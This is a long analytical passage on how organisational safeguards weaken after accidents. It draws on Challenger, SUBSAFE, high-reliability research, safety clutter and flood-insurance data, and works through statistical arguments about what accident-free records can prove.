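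Vaughan also explains why the warnings looked weaker at the time than they do now, in a 2002 paper that a reader quotes at length beneath Schneier's *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*. Some signals were mixed, as when the second flight had erosion but several flights after it had no damage. Others were weak because the conditions behind them seemed unlikely to recur, such as the cold of January 1985, which Thiokol called the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Others had become routine, because engineers expected some erosion once they had raised the test pressure. Nearly every part of the shuttle came back with some anomaly, so one more did not stand out. Vaughan suggests that the same damage might have stopped the flights if it had all occurred on a single mission.

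The official view was harsher. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, summarises the Commission as concluding that managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. The phrase combines the accusation that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives with a different one, that they should have recognised the hazard but may have sincerely believed the joints were safe.

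Some of the evidence is hard to explain on Vaughan's account. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the Commission found that Marshall had not done so. Two officials said NASA had approved the 1983 waiver so that the sixth flight could go ahead, although the man who signed it denied any connection. Boisjoly believed managers were under heavy pressure to launch. Not everyone came to see the deviation as normal, either. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned in writing of "a catastrophe of the highest order", and his colleague Robert Ebeling thought Thiokol should stop shipping motors until it had solved the problem.

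However, Mulloy ordered a full review of all previous erosion after the cold flight of January 1985, which would be odd if he were hiding a known danger. Even Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable with continuing to fly under normal circumstances. Vaughan's account therefore seems better for the years of gradual acceptance, but it is less convincing for the last evening, when engineers told managers plainly that this launch was outside their experience. The choice between the accounts matters for prevention because the threat of punishment may deter a calculating manager but will do little to change the mind of one who thinks the equipment is safe.

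The term is also used for cases that Vaughan's account does not cover. Schneier, a security expert, applies it to organisations in which "flagrant violations of procedure become normal". His example is a crew of pilots who ignored their checklists. The reader who quotes Vaughan objects that her subject was people who thought they were following the rules. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to AI companies and keeps closer to her meaning. It concludes that adding rules is unlikely to be enough where the drift happens through rule-following.

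Challenger alone is not enough evidence to choose between this view and the view that cost and workload are to blame. NASA chose Thiokol largely because it was cheap, and the launch schedule was tight. Production pressure is part of Vaughan's explanation too.

### What 24 successful flights could prove

By January 1986 the shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, in which he asked how much confidence such a record could justify. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

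Suppose that each flight has the same chance p of a loss, independently of the others. The chance of 24 flights in a row without one is then (1 − p)^24. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5 per cent chance:

(1 − p)^24 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.117

The record was therefore compatible with a risk as high as nearly 12 per cent per flight, or about one loss in every nine flights. It also fitted both estimates. Twenty-four clean flights had a 79 per cent chance of happening if the engineers were right and a 99.98 per cent chance if the managers were. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should have shifted only to 56 to 44 in favour of the managers. Bringing the upper bound down to 1 in 100 would have taken 299 clean flights, and 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000. The shuttles eventually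 flew 135 times, with a second loss, Columbia, in 2003, so the engineers' estimate was much closer.

Other evidence was available. The range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fair estimate for a mature design, and that special care might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that these rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

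The condition of the seals was also much more informative than the count of safe landings. Managers had argued that erosion a third of a radius deep left a safety factor of three, because a test ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman compared this to a bridge designed to carry its load without damage. If that load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed and there was no safety factor.

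He found that standards had slipped in a similar way for the shuttle's main engines. The original rule allowed a part to run for a given time only if two samples had each lasted twice as long. After some turbine blades cracked at the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA made that time the limit. Officials could describe the limit as cautious because one set of blades had lasted 3,800 seconds without a crack. However, two other sets that ran at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them, and later tests found cracks after as little as 1,150 seconds. Finally, officials argued that only a broken blade counted as a failure, and by that definition no engine had failed.

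### Why a lucky escape reassures people

The calculation counts a flight that nearly ended in disaster as a success. Of the shuttle's first 24 flights, 14 came back with some sign of damage, heat or escaping gas at a booster's seals. Those flights could have alarmed NASA or reassured it, depending on whether people focused on the damage or the safe landing.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, tested which response is more common. In one experiment, participants read about a manager who had made questionable decisions on an unmanned spacecraft project. The decisions were the same in every version, but the mission succeeded in one, failed in another, and escaped failure only by luck in a third. Participants judged the lucky manager much as they judged the successful one, and more favorably than the one whose mission had failed.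 In another experiment, participants directing a simulated Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on in threatening weather. Those who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to take the risk.

In these experiments, a lucky escape made people bolder even without the budget and schedule pressures that complicate the Challenger case. But the participants were responding to stories and a game, and were not responsible for anyone's life. The results support the mechanism but do not show how quickly it would weaken a real safeguard.

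### Forgetting as a separate cause

An organisation can also lose a safeguard because nobody remembers why it exists. The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz argued in *Lessons from Disaster* (1993) that only people, not organisations, have memories, and that people change jobs or retire after some years. Their successors inherit a rule that takes time every week, without knowing the reason for it. Dropping the rule seems sensible, and nobody left at the plant can explain the accident that led to it.

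Forgetting differs from drawing the wrong lesson from success, because the newcomers may have drawn no lesson at all. False confidence should grow with each uneventful operation, so it could appear within a few years in a busy organisation with a stable staff, as it did at NASA. Forgetting should depend more on staff turnover and time, so it could affect even a plant that hardly operates. Studies of accident statistics can partly test this by measuring how fast the effect of past experience fades.

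NASA had a little of this problem too. Mulloy joined the booster programme in November 1982, after the design disputes of the 1970s. Documents at Marshall and Thiokol kept listing the field joint as 1R long after NASA had removed the R. The chief of the astronaut office called it "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about", although he had not forgotten the problem but had never known about it.

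Toft (1992) complicates Kletz's argument in *The Failure of Hindsight* by pointing out that people often know the cause of a disaster beforehand and do little or nothing about it, even when it has happened before. Kletz recommended that companies write the reason for each rule into the rule itself, with an account of the accident behind it, and that nobody remove equipment without first finding out why it was there. These measures would help a newcomer who is about to abolish a rule, but they would have helped less with the O-rings, because the engineers at Marshall and Thiokol knew exactly what the second ring was for and spent years disagreeing about whether it worked.

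## The view that relaxing safeguards is often justified

Unlike the explanations based on cost pressure and false confidence, a third view holds that organisations often didn't need the protection they lost. People write many safety rules soon after an accident, when they are under pressure to do something, and some of those rules cost more than they are worth or create new dangers. Dropping such a rule corrects a mistake and frees money and attention for better uses.

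### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky asked whether adding safety measures makes people safer. He concluded that it is usually better to learn from errors and recover from them than to try to prevent every harm in advance. He had already made this argument in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* dated 1 April, four days after the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

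In the letter, Wildavsky contrasts anticipation, which means preventing harms, with resilience, the capacity to recover from them. Possible harms are endless compared with those that have occurred, so a society that tries to guard against all of them uses up resources it will need when something unexpected happens. He would guard only against the most likely or most dangerous harms and deal with the rest as they came. According to *Risks in the Modern World*, a summary by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, Wildavsky's ideas imply that a safety rule should save more people than it kills. A costly rule can kill by making people poorer and so less able to afford medical care and good food.

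The argument works only if people can recover from their errors. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, accept that when a slight error could spread into a catastrophe, people have to anticipate the "difficulties from which we could not recover". For example, nobody could sensibly have used trial and error to find out how much refrigeration the MIC tank at Bhopal needed.

### Safeguards that interfere with each other

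Nichols and Wildavsky, in *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987), argue that adding safety devices one at a time can make a reactor less safe. One of their examples is the snubber, a shock absorber that anchors pipes to the reactor building in case of an earthquake. An inspector at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told them that "four snubbers have become 4,000 or 5,000". Snubbers can fail, and they get in the way of people inspecting the pipes. In older, cramped plants, workers may receive more radiation because the same job takes longer. Snubbers also hold the pipes rigid, which increases the stress on them in normal operation because pipes go through large temperature changes every time a reactor starts up or shuts down. This happens far more often than an earthquake.

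Tests can do harm too. Crews often have to disable a safety system to test it, and they may reconnect it wrongly. The owner of the St Lucie plant in Florida proposed starting its emergency diesel generators briefly whenever the power grid was on alert, to check that they worked. NRC staff decided not to require this, because running the generators without a load could make them less reliable in a real emergency.

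The earlier formula for standby equipment, λT/2, leaves such costs out. Suppose that each test puts the device out of service for a fraction τ of a year. The average probability that it is unavailable is then roughly

λT/2 + τ/T

The average probability that the device is unavailable is smallest when the interval between tests is T = √(2τ/λ), where τ is the time each test takes it out of service and λ is its failure rate. If a device has 0.02 failures a year and each test takes it out of service for one day, the best interval is about six months, and the average probability is about 0.010. Monthly tests would raise it to 0.034. A plant that moved from monthly to half-yearly tests would therefore strengthen the safeguard by relaxing its rule. But the formula does not justify testing only every four years, which would raise the probability to 0.041.

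### Safety clutter

In 2018 the safety researchers Drew Rae, David Provan, David Weber and Sidney Dekker coined the term "safety clutter" for procedures, documents, roles and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that don't make the work safer. According to *Safety clutter* (2026), by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, the 2018 study found that clutter builds up when organisations duplicate activities that serve the same purpose, extend rules to people who don't face the hazard, or turn simple precautions into elaborate procedures. Accidents often prompt people to add safety work, but there are few occasions to remove any. A researcher quoted in myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it* said that none of the organisations studied demanded evidence before adding an activity.

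In *Safety clutter and what to do about it*, Provan (2020) describes a mine where managers were pleased that workers filled in hundreds of risk-assessment cards a day. He and the managers went through a month's worth, about 8,000 cards, and found two that identified a hazard. The same worker had filled in both, on consecutive days, about the same broken machine. On the third day the machine was still broken, but the job needed doing, so the worker did it and went back to ticking every box.

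After running three focus groups and visiting 11 construction sites, Raheemy and colleagues concluded that the response to a serious accident can itself become clutter. One participant complained that after any accident "they want everyone to retake training that they have already taken". Lim, Lingard and colleagues (2025), in *Decluttering Safety*, interviewed 18 people in Australian construction, including regulators and trade unionists. A union representative said they could not remember a 32-page safety document after the first few pages. An employers' representative said nobody read such documents, so companies had added a hazard card covering the same material.

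These studies show that people in the industry regard a good deal of safety work as useless, but they don't show that removing it is safe. Raheemy and colleagues did not measure whether any activity prevented injuries, and they say more evidence is needed to link clutter to serious injuries. Lim and colleagues note that nobody has properly tested what happens when organisations remove supposed clutter. Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* describes a trial at an Australian water utility, which found that the paperwork had little to do with keeping crews safe and that removing clutter raised productivity. However, the trial covered highly repetitive, routine work.

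That limit matters because workers can easily tell that one card duplicates another, but they learn little from daily experience about a disaster that might happen once in thirty years. The slip blinds at Bhopal could well have seemed unnecessary to someone who had often washed the pipes without them.

### Whether paper rules can grow while safeguards decay

Even if rules are much easier to add than to remove, safeguards can still weaken, because an organisation can gain rules and lose protection at the same time. After Three Mile Island, the NRC greatly expanded its requirements and diverted staff from routine inspections. Its representatives later admitted to a US House committee that it was completing only about 30 per cent of the inspections it was supposed to do. Nichols and Wildavsky suggest that this diversion may have contributed to a leak at the Indian Point plant in New York in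 1982. That link is speculative, but the missed inspections were themselves a loss of protection.

Provan describes a similar problem with work permits. Some companies required permits for high-risk jobs and, because they thought this worked, extended them to every job. Workers then had to fill in five or ten times as many permits. They became very quick at it and no longer thought differently about the roughly 20 per cent of jobs that were really dangerous. An auditor would have seen wider coverage, although the safeguard had weakened for the dangerous jobs.

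As Provan points out, an inspection that adds 30 minutes to a worker's day rarely comes with 30 minutes less of other work, so the worker has to take the time from something else. Removing a useless form could therefore strengthen the useful checks, which partly reconciles the clutter argument with the view that workload wears safeguards down. But a manager who needs savings could also cut the useful checks and call it removing clutter. Raheemy and colleagues and Lim and colleagues both warn that organisations may remove things that were protecting people.

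### What ten quiet years are worth

The other main argument for relaxing a safeguard is that a quiet period is evidence of low risk. In principle this is right. Suppose that a company expects 0.1 accidents a year at an unprotected plant, and is about as sure of this as if it had seen one accident in ten years. (In statistical terms, this is a gamma prior with shape 1 and 10 years.) It can then update its estimate with a simple formula:

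estimated accidents a year = (1 + later accidents) / (10 + later unprotected years)

An accident in the first year would raise the estimate to 2/11, or 0.18. Ten years without another accident would then lower it to 2/21, or 0.095. The higher the estimate, the more the company should be willing to spend on prevention. A sensible organisation would therefore tighten safeguards sharply after an accident and relax them gradually afterwards, so this pattern alone doesn't show that anyone has become careless.

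However, organisations usually have their safeguards on during the quiet period. The economist Joshua Aizenman modelled this problem for financial regulation in 2009. In his model, regulation is costly and regulators do not know how likely a crisis is, so they regulate according to how much danger they see. Calm years lower their estimate, so they regulate less, which makes a crisis more likely. As Aizenman puts it, "the better the regulator's performance, the lower the demand for its services". Politics adds to the problem because the cost of the rules is visible, while preventing a crisis, like preventing a factory breakdown, brings little credit. The partial rollback of American bank rules in 2018, ten years after the financial crisis, fits this pattern.

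A manager at the plant can easily make the same mistake. Suppose an accident costs $50 million, and a safeguard costing $3 million a year stops 90 per cent of accidents. With 0.1 accidents expected a year without it, the safeguard saves 0.9 × 0.1 × $50 million, or $4.5 million a year, so the company installs it. After ten years without an accident, the manager puts those years into the formula and gets 1/20, or 0.05 accidents a year. The safeguard now seems to save only $2.25 million a year, less than it costs, so the manager drops it.

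But the safeguard was stopping nine accidents in ten during those years, so each year exposed the plant to only a tenth of the usual danger. Ten such years count as one unprotected year, so the estimate should have fallen only to 1/11, or 0.091.

| | Ignoring the safeguard | Allowing for the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected years that ten quiet years are worth | 10 | 1 |
| Estimated accidents a year without the safeguard | 0.05 | 0.091 |
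| What the safeguard saves a year | $2.25 million | $4.1 million |
| What it costs a year | $3 million | $3 million |
| Decision | Drop it | Keep it |

Dropping the safeguard would raise the expected number of accidents from about one every 110 years to one every 11, at a net cost of about $1.1 million a year. Ten years without an accident were also likely whatever the true risk. Even if the plant would have had 0.1 accidents a year without the safeguard, it had a 90 per cent chance of having none in that time with it.

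The safeguard stops being worth its cost when the estimate falls below 0.067, which takes five quiet years without it or fifty with it. The manager who ignores this difference would conclude after only five quiet years with the safeguard that it was no longer worth its cost. The problem is worse with better safeguards, because if this one had stopped 99 per cent of accidents, ten quiet years with it would have provided little more evidence than a month without it.

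So relaxing safeguards is still often justified, but only if it is done slowly. In this example, the estimate should fall by about 9 per cent in ten years, but the manager cuts it by half.

### When quiet is a reason to relax

A period without accidents is good evidence for relaxing a safeguard when something other than the safeguard explains it. If similar plants have run without the safeguard for years and had no accidents, all of those years are evidence that it can be relaxed.

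A company can also learn more from its own plant by counting how often the safeguard had to act. Suppose the safeguard is a relief valve that opens only when an accident would otherwise follow, and a reliable instrument records every opening. If the valve has not opened in ten years, the danger has not arisen in that time, and the manager's estimate of 0.05 is right after all. If it has opened once, the estimate is 2/20, or 0.1, and the valve is worth $4.5 million a year again, even though the plant still has not had an accident. This method works only for safeguards that leave a trace when they act, unlike a slip blind that keeps water out of a tank.

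It also matters whether the safeguard was working. If a proof test shows that the valve had been stuck shut for all ten years, the plant was unprotected throughout, and the absence of accidents is much stronger evidence about the hazard than anyone had thought. A company that doesn't test its safeguards can't tell which of these calculations applies to it.

Some good reasons for relaxing a safeguard have nothing to do with a lack of recent accidents. Provan mentions a company that made drivers fill in a form with their route and rest stops, and kept the form after installing a system that tracked every vehicle continuously. The form had lost its purpose whether or not anyone had crashed. But the view applies only to decisions to relax safeguards, so it can't justify unplanned decay like that of Bhopal's flare.

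An accident-free record is least useful where an accident would be catastrophic. If the accident in the example cost $5 billion instead of $50 million, the company would need almost 1,500 accident-free years without the safeguard to justify dropping it. The 24 safe shuttle flights before Challenger could not rule out a risk of nearly 12 per cent per flight. For hazards on this scale, a company needs some other reason to relax safeguards, such as a change that reduces the hazard.

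## The view that decay can be prevented

The fourth view is that safeguards tend to weaken but do not have to. A few organisations seem to have done dangerous work for decades without growing careless, and supporters of this view think others can learn from them. Their best example is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which lost no certified submarines in its first 50 years. Critics doubt that such records prove much, and SUBSAFE had become lax after about twenty years.

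### High-reliability organisations

In the 1980s, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that had to avoid serious failures and almost always did. They chose Pacific Gas & Electric's power grid, air traffic control, and flight operations on American aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how they followed two carriers, under four captains, through training and across the Pacific.

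Half the officers on an aircraft carrier leave every year, and almost the whole crew changes every forty months. Kletz blamed this kind of turnover for the loss of safeguards whose purpose nobody remembers, but Rochlin and colleagues think it helped carriers retain their lessons. Constant retraining meant that nearly everyone aboard was teaching someone else. New officers questioned the usual ways of working, and experienced petty officers defended them. The researchers considered a stable, routine civilian workplace more likely to become complacent.

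They also noticed that anyone on the flight deck, however junior, had a duty to stop operations if they saw a danger. Nobody needed permission or got into trouble for a false alarm.

Crews also habitually checked each other's work. Landing aircraft catch a cable connected to engines below the deck, and crews must set the engines for each aircraft's weight and speed. A separate team in its own compartment set each of the four engines by hand, so one team's mistake could not put all four at the wrong setting. As many as a dozen people listened to the settings over the ship's communication system, ready to react to anything unusual. By April 1987, aircraft had made 250,000 such landings on the carrier Enterprise, and no recorded setting error had caused the loss of an aircraft.

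That record is much more informative than the shuttle's 24 flights before Challenger. By the same 95 per cent calculation, it rules out a risk above about 1 in 83,000 per landing. But crews did not have to report the errors they caught, so the record doesn't show whether mistakes were rare or the cross-checks were catching them every week.

Karl Weick, an organisational psychologist who also studied carriers, later worked with Kathleen Sutcliffe to turn such habits into general principles. These include a preoccupation with failure, a reluctance to simplify, and deference to whoever knows most about a problem, whatever their rank. Weick also argued that organisations can learn from stories, simulations and imagined accidents where Wildavsky's trial and error is too dangerous. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that engineers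 already imagine accidents when they analyse hazards, and do so more rigorously.

The carrier study has two weaknesses as evidence that decay is preventable. First, the researchers picked organisations with good records and admitted they had done little to compare them with others, so carriers with bad records might have had the same habits. Second, good habits did not make up for time at sea lost to cost-cutting. One ship that lost two weeks of preparation had to finish training during a demanding exercise, at visibly higher risk.

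### How SUBSAFE works

The submarine USS Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive, killing all 129 people aboard. *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2003) gave a congressional committee the Navy's account of the loss and of SUBSAFE, the programme that followed. Sullivan wrote as an insider, since he was in charge of SUBSAFE's technical requirements.

The exact cause is unknown, but the Navy believes that at least one pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Spray caused short circuits, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the system for blowing water out of the ballast tanks. Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the condition that this did not delay the ship. The other joints did not get this test before the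 submarine went to sea. Fourteen per cent of those tested were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were.

The Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months later and limited it to keeping water out of submarines and bringing them back to the surface if water gets in. Other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. SUBSAFE's narrow scope offers some protection against safety clutter, since staff can tell which parts and jobs the rules cover.

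SUBSAFE divides authority among three groups. Programme managers are responsible for cost and schedule. Technical authorities set the standards, and only they can approve an exception. A separate safety office audits the work. All three take part in certifying a submarine, and any of them can stop the process until a problem is resolved. At NASA, by contrast, Mulloy had been able to waive his own launch constraint.

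The Navy will not certify work, however well done, without what it calls objective quality evidence, such as weld records and test results signed by the person who did the work. The burden of proof is on the people who want to go ahead, unlike on the night before Challenger's launch.

Certification also has to be maintained. Anyone who later works on a certified part must record the job and sign for it, and the Navy tracks periodic inspections so that none is skipped. A plant that tracked its proof tests this way would have noticed if they were slipping from every year to every four. Auditors examine individual submarines and the organisations that work on them, including private shipyards and the Navy's own headquarters.

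Staff must also attend annual training about Thresher. They watch a video and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while the instructors remind them that people were dying as it happened. This training comes close to what Kletz recommended. The Navy also holds an annual memorial, which NAVSEA's *Thresher 59th Remembrance, SUBSAFE Program* (2022) describes.

### Counting lost submarines

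According to Sullivan, the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the next 40 years it lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard.

Scorpion did not have SUBSAFE certification. Sullivan adds that the evidence points to a cause the programme would not have addressed, though this is the Navy's judgment about its own programme, and people still dispute why Scorpion sank. Whatever the cause, this was a coverage gap, because the submarine was at sea without a safeguard that had existed for five years. It is fair to leave Scorpion out when asking whether certified submarines are safe, but not when asking how well the Navy protected its crews after 1963.

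If losses had continued at the old rate, the Navy would have expected about 13 in those 40 years. Assuming that losses occur independently at a constant rate, the chance of seeing no more than one is

e^(−13.3) × (1 + 13.3) ≈ 1 in 40,000

So something other than luck had improved, but it is much harder to say that SUBSAFE was the reason, because the earlier period runs from the submarines of the First World War to the nuclear ones of the 1960s. If better designs had already reduced the rate to one loss every ten years by 1963, the chance of no more than one loss in the next 40 years would have been about 9 per cent, even if SUBSAFE had achieved nothing.

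The record of certified submarines has a similar limit. Rear Admiral J. Clarke Orzalli, who once chaired the programme's oversight committee, counted no losses among them in 50 years. At the 95 per cent level, that is still compatible with an underlying rate of one loss every 17 years. The uncertainty is greater still, because the Navy's fleet was not fully certified from the start.

The Navy's audits are better evidence than the number of submarines lost. In 1984, after two decades without losing a certified submarine, the Navy ordered a thorough evaluation of SUBSAFE, and the next year it set up the independent safety office. Audits found discrepancies, and several SUBSAFE components failed. Senior reviewers then found, as Sullivan told Congress, "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements.

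The second view predicts this decay, which happened even though the Navy replayed the sound of a collapsing hull to prevent it. Unlike NASA, the Navy found the problem before a certified submarine sank. It had some outside help, since the loss of Challenger in January 1986 made the review more urgent. SUBSAFE is therefore better evidence that an organisation can detect and reverse decay than that it can avoid decay altogether. Even after the repair, Sullivan worried in 2003 that staff cuts would soon leave the Navy short of engineers to oversee submarine work.

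### Perrow's and Sagan's replies

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems no amount of discipline will prevent accidents. He developed this idea, known as normal accident theory, after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Dulac and colleagues summarise it in terms of two properties. A system is interactively complex if its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. It is tightly coupled if a change in one part rapidly affects others, leaving little time to intervene. In a system with both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident that nobody could have foreseen.

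Adding safeguards may not help, because each one makes the system more complex and can encourage people to take more risks. In 1966, for example, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow concluded that people should not build such systems if an accident would be catastrophic.

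Perrow's theory doesn't depend on decay. Unforeseeable interactions could cause an accident even with every safeguard at full strength, so an organisation that maintained its safeguards perfectly would not prove him wrong. Accidents at badly maintained plants also give him little support. Rochlin and colleagues list Bhopal among the disasters that fit Perrow's criteria, but the plant's refrigeration was off and its flare was dismantled, and these failures are enough to explain why the gas got out.

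The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned whether a good safety record shows that an organisation is reliable. In *The Limits of Safety*, published in the 1990s, he compared the two schools using archives on American nuclear weapons, which had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion. The organisations in charge of the weapons were highly reliable by that record alone, but Sagan found a history of close calls from which they had learned poorly.

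Defenders of high-reliability research can answer that a close call may show a safeguard working, as when someone listening in on an aircraft carrier catches a wrong setting. That is true of some close calls, but others end well by chance. To tell them apart, somebody has to record what kept each one from becoming an accident. The finding about poor learning is harder to answer, because learning from near misses is one of the habits supposed to make these organisations safe.

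### Leveson's criticism of both schools

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks that Perrow is too pessimistic and that the high-reliability researchers studied the wrong organisations. In the paper with Dulac and Marais, she argues that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately avoided tight coupling. They divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Similarly, a carrier in peacetime can delay landings or send aircraft elsewhere. If she is right, these organisations are safe for reasons that Perrow would accept, and studying them reveals little about how to run a system that is both complex and tightly coupled. But Rochlin and colleagues had described the carriers as working under great time pressure with little room for error.

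The paper objects that Perrow considered only one way of making systems safer, adding backups. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, simplify the design or loosen the coupling. None of these has to make the system more complex. The owners of the Bhopal plant, for instance, could have stored less methyl isocyanate (MIC).

Leveson also objects that reliability and safety are different. A component is reliable if it does what its designers specified, but whether that is safe depends on the circumstances. According to the usual explanation, the Mars Polar Lander was lost because its software mistook a signal from the unfolding legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The legs and the software had both worked as specified, so checking that each part met its specification would not have revealed the problem.

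Leveson (2026) goes further in *Safety-III*, a paper mainly about healthcare, where high-reliability ideas are popular. Much like the second view, she blames most major accidents on the overconfidence that comes with success. She also says that organisations which followed high-reliability principles "religiously" have had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years. As examples, she cites the official reports on two accidents at BP operations, the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

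That charge would be very damaging if true, but two accidents involving one company are weak evidence for it, and Leveson doesn't show in the paper that BP practised the principles rather than just endorsing them. A defender could say that BP never really practised them. But a defender who says this after every accident, and only after accidents, makes the theory impossible to test.

Leveson doesn't think that decay is inevitable either. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* presents SUBSAFE as a success and lists its special effort to spot and fight complacency among its strengths. In her view, an organisation should work out in advance how its safeguards could weaken and watch for those changes. For safety, she would rely more on the design of the whole system, including who can overrule whom, than on the alertness of the people who work in it.

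### Luck, and the pressure of competition

The two camps disagree first about how much a good safety record proves. A record can soon rule out a high risk in frequent operations such as carrier landings, but when disasters are rare, it can't show within any reasonable time whether an organisation is disciplined or lucky. SUBSAFE's record showed no lost submarines in 1985, when its standards were slipping, and none after the Navy had tightened them again. Inspections of the safeguards showed the difference, and any organisation can carry them out without waiting for an accident.

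They also disagree about whether such discipline could exist in a company with competitors. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote that leaders of high-reliability organisations give priority to both safety and performance, and that everyone agrees on these goals. Dulac and colleagues reply that such agreement is easy in air traffic control, which exists largely to keep aircraft apart. In peacetime the Navy can keep a submarine in port until it meets the standard, but a company that holds back a product may lose its customers.

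But private shipyards build and repair submarines under SUBSAFE. They comply because the Navy writes the requirements into their contracts, audits the yards, and can refuse to certify the result. Airlines compete with one another, yet Leveson describes the fall in aviation accidents as spectacular. Regulators license aircraft and crews and check how airlines operate, so an airline cannot easily gain an advantage by dropping a safeguard that its rivals must keep.

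Discipline can therefore last under commercial pressure, but in both cases someone outside the company can enforce it. Dulac and colleagues suggest outside enforcement to keep budget and schedule pressure from reducing safety work. A company that adopts strict rules on its own bears the cost and delay while its competitors do not, and the managers under that pressure can change the rules.

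## Do safeguards measurably weaken as an accident recedes?

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from organisations that had a disaster or that researchers admired for avoiding one, such as aircraft carriers and SUBSAFE. Because these cases were chosen for their outcomes, it is hard to say whether safeguards generally weaken as an accident recedes, or whether weak safeguards make the next accident more likely.

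### What accident inquiries leave out

Suppose ten plants have accidents and investigators find decayed safeguards at nine of them. How strongly this suggests that decay causes accidents depends partly on how common decay was at plants that had no accident, and the investigators don't visit those plants.

| | Decayed safeguards | Sound safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that had an accident | 9 | 1 |
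| Plants that had none | unknown | unknown |

Suppose an industry has 1,000 plants, ten of which had accidents, and inquiries found decayed safeguards at nine of the ten. If safeguards had also decayed at 891 of the other 990 plants, the risk of an accident was 1 per cent both with decay (9 of 900) and without it (1 of 100), so decay did not predict accidents. If they had decayed at only 291 of the others, the risk was 3 per cent with decay (9 of 300) and about 0.14 per cent without it (1 of 700), a 21-fold difference. The ten inquiry reports would be identical in both cases because they cover only the plants that had accidents.

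Accident inquiries also don't show whether safeguards weaken over time. An investigator who finds a seized valve after an explosion hasn't learned whether valves seize more often twenty years after the previous accident than two years after it.

Barkett and colleagues, who apply Vaughan's ideas to AI companies, accept much of this. They chose Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. They also cite a 2023 review by Nejc Sedlar and colleagues of 33 studies from oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. Barkett and colleagues say it found consistent evidence of the same dynamics in all five industries.

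Thirty-three studies are better evidence than three cases, but they probably still aren't a representative sample. The review covered work that applied the concept of normalization of deviance, and researchers are likely to apply it where they already suspect that something has gone wrong. The review is good evidence that the process can occur in all these industries, but it doesn't show what share of organisations the process affects.

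In his master's thesis, *Fighting the Fire in Our Own House*, Cavnor (2018) looked for normalized deviance in the Dallas fire department, which he chose as representative of large American departments. He reviewed its procedures, its reports on past incidents and almost 2,000 injury claims from a 17-year period. He did not find widespread deviance in the emergency procedures, but he saw a trend toward abnormal decisions in rare, high-risk incidents and concluded that the department was drifting toward failure.

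Those two conclusions are less contradictory than they look, because a department's written procedures are unlikely to show that people habitually ignore them. Cavnor was a lieutenant in the department, so he had inside knowledge but was not fully independent. Still, a partly negative result is useful, and a study that started from a disaster would have been unlikely to produce one.

### Flood insurance

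Researchers can get around the selection problem by studying floods, because almost every part of the United States floods eventually. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) used purchases of flood insurance to measure how seriously homeowners took the risk. In his data, 92 per cent of counties had at least one major flood between 1990 and 2007. Homeowners decide every year whether to buy the insurance, and the federal government sets the rates nationally, so a flood does not make a local policy more expensive. Gallagher compared each community's purchases with its own in the year before a flood, and allowed for anything else that affected its whole state in a given year.

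Insurance purchases showed no trend before a flood. They rose by 8 per cent in the year of the flood, peaked a year later at 9 per cent above the earlier level, and then steadily declined. After nine years, Gallagher could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. When another flood came, purchases rose and fell in the same way. The rise was as large after less costly floods as after costlier ones. Communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one had about a third of the increase, and it lasted six years.

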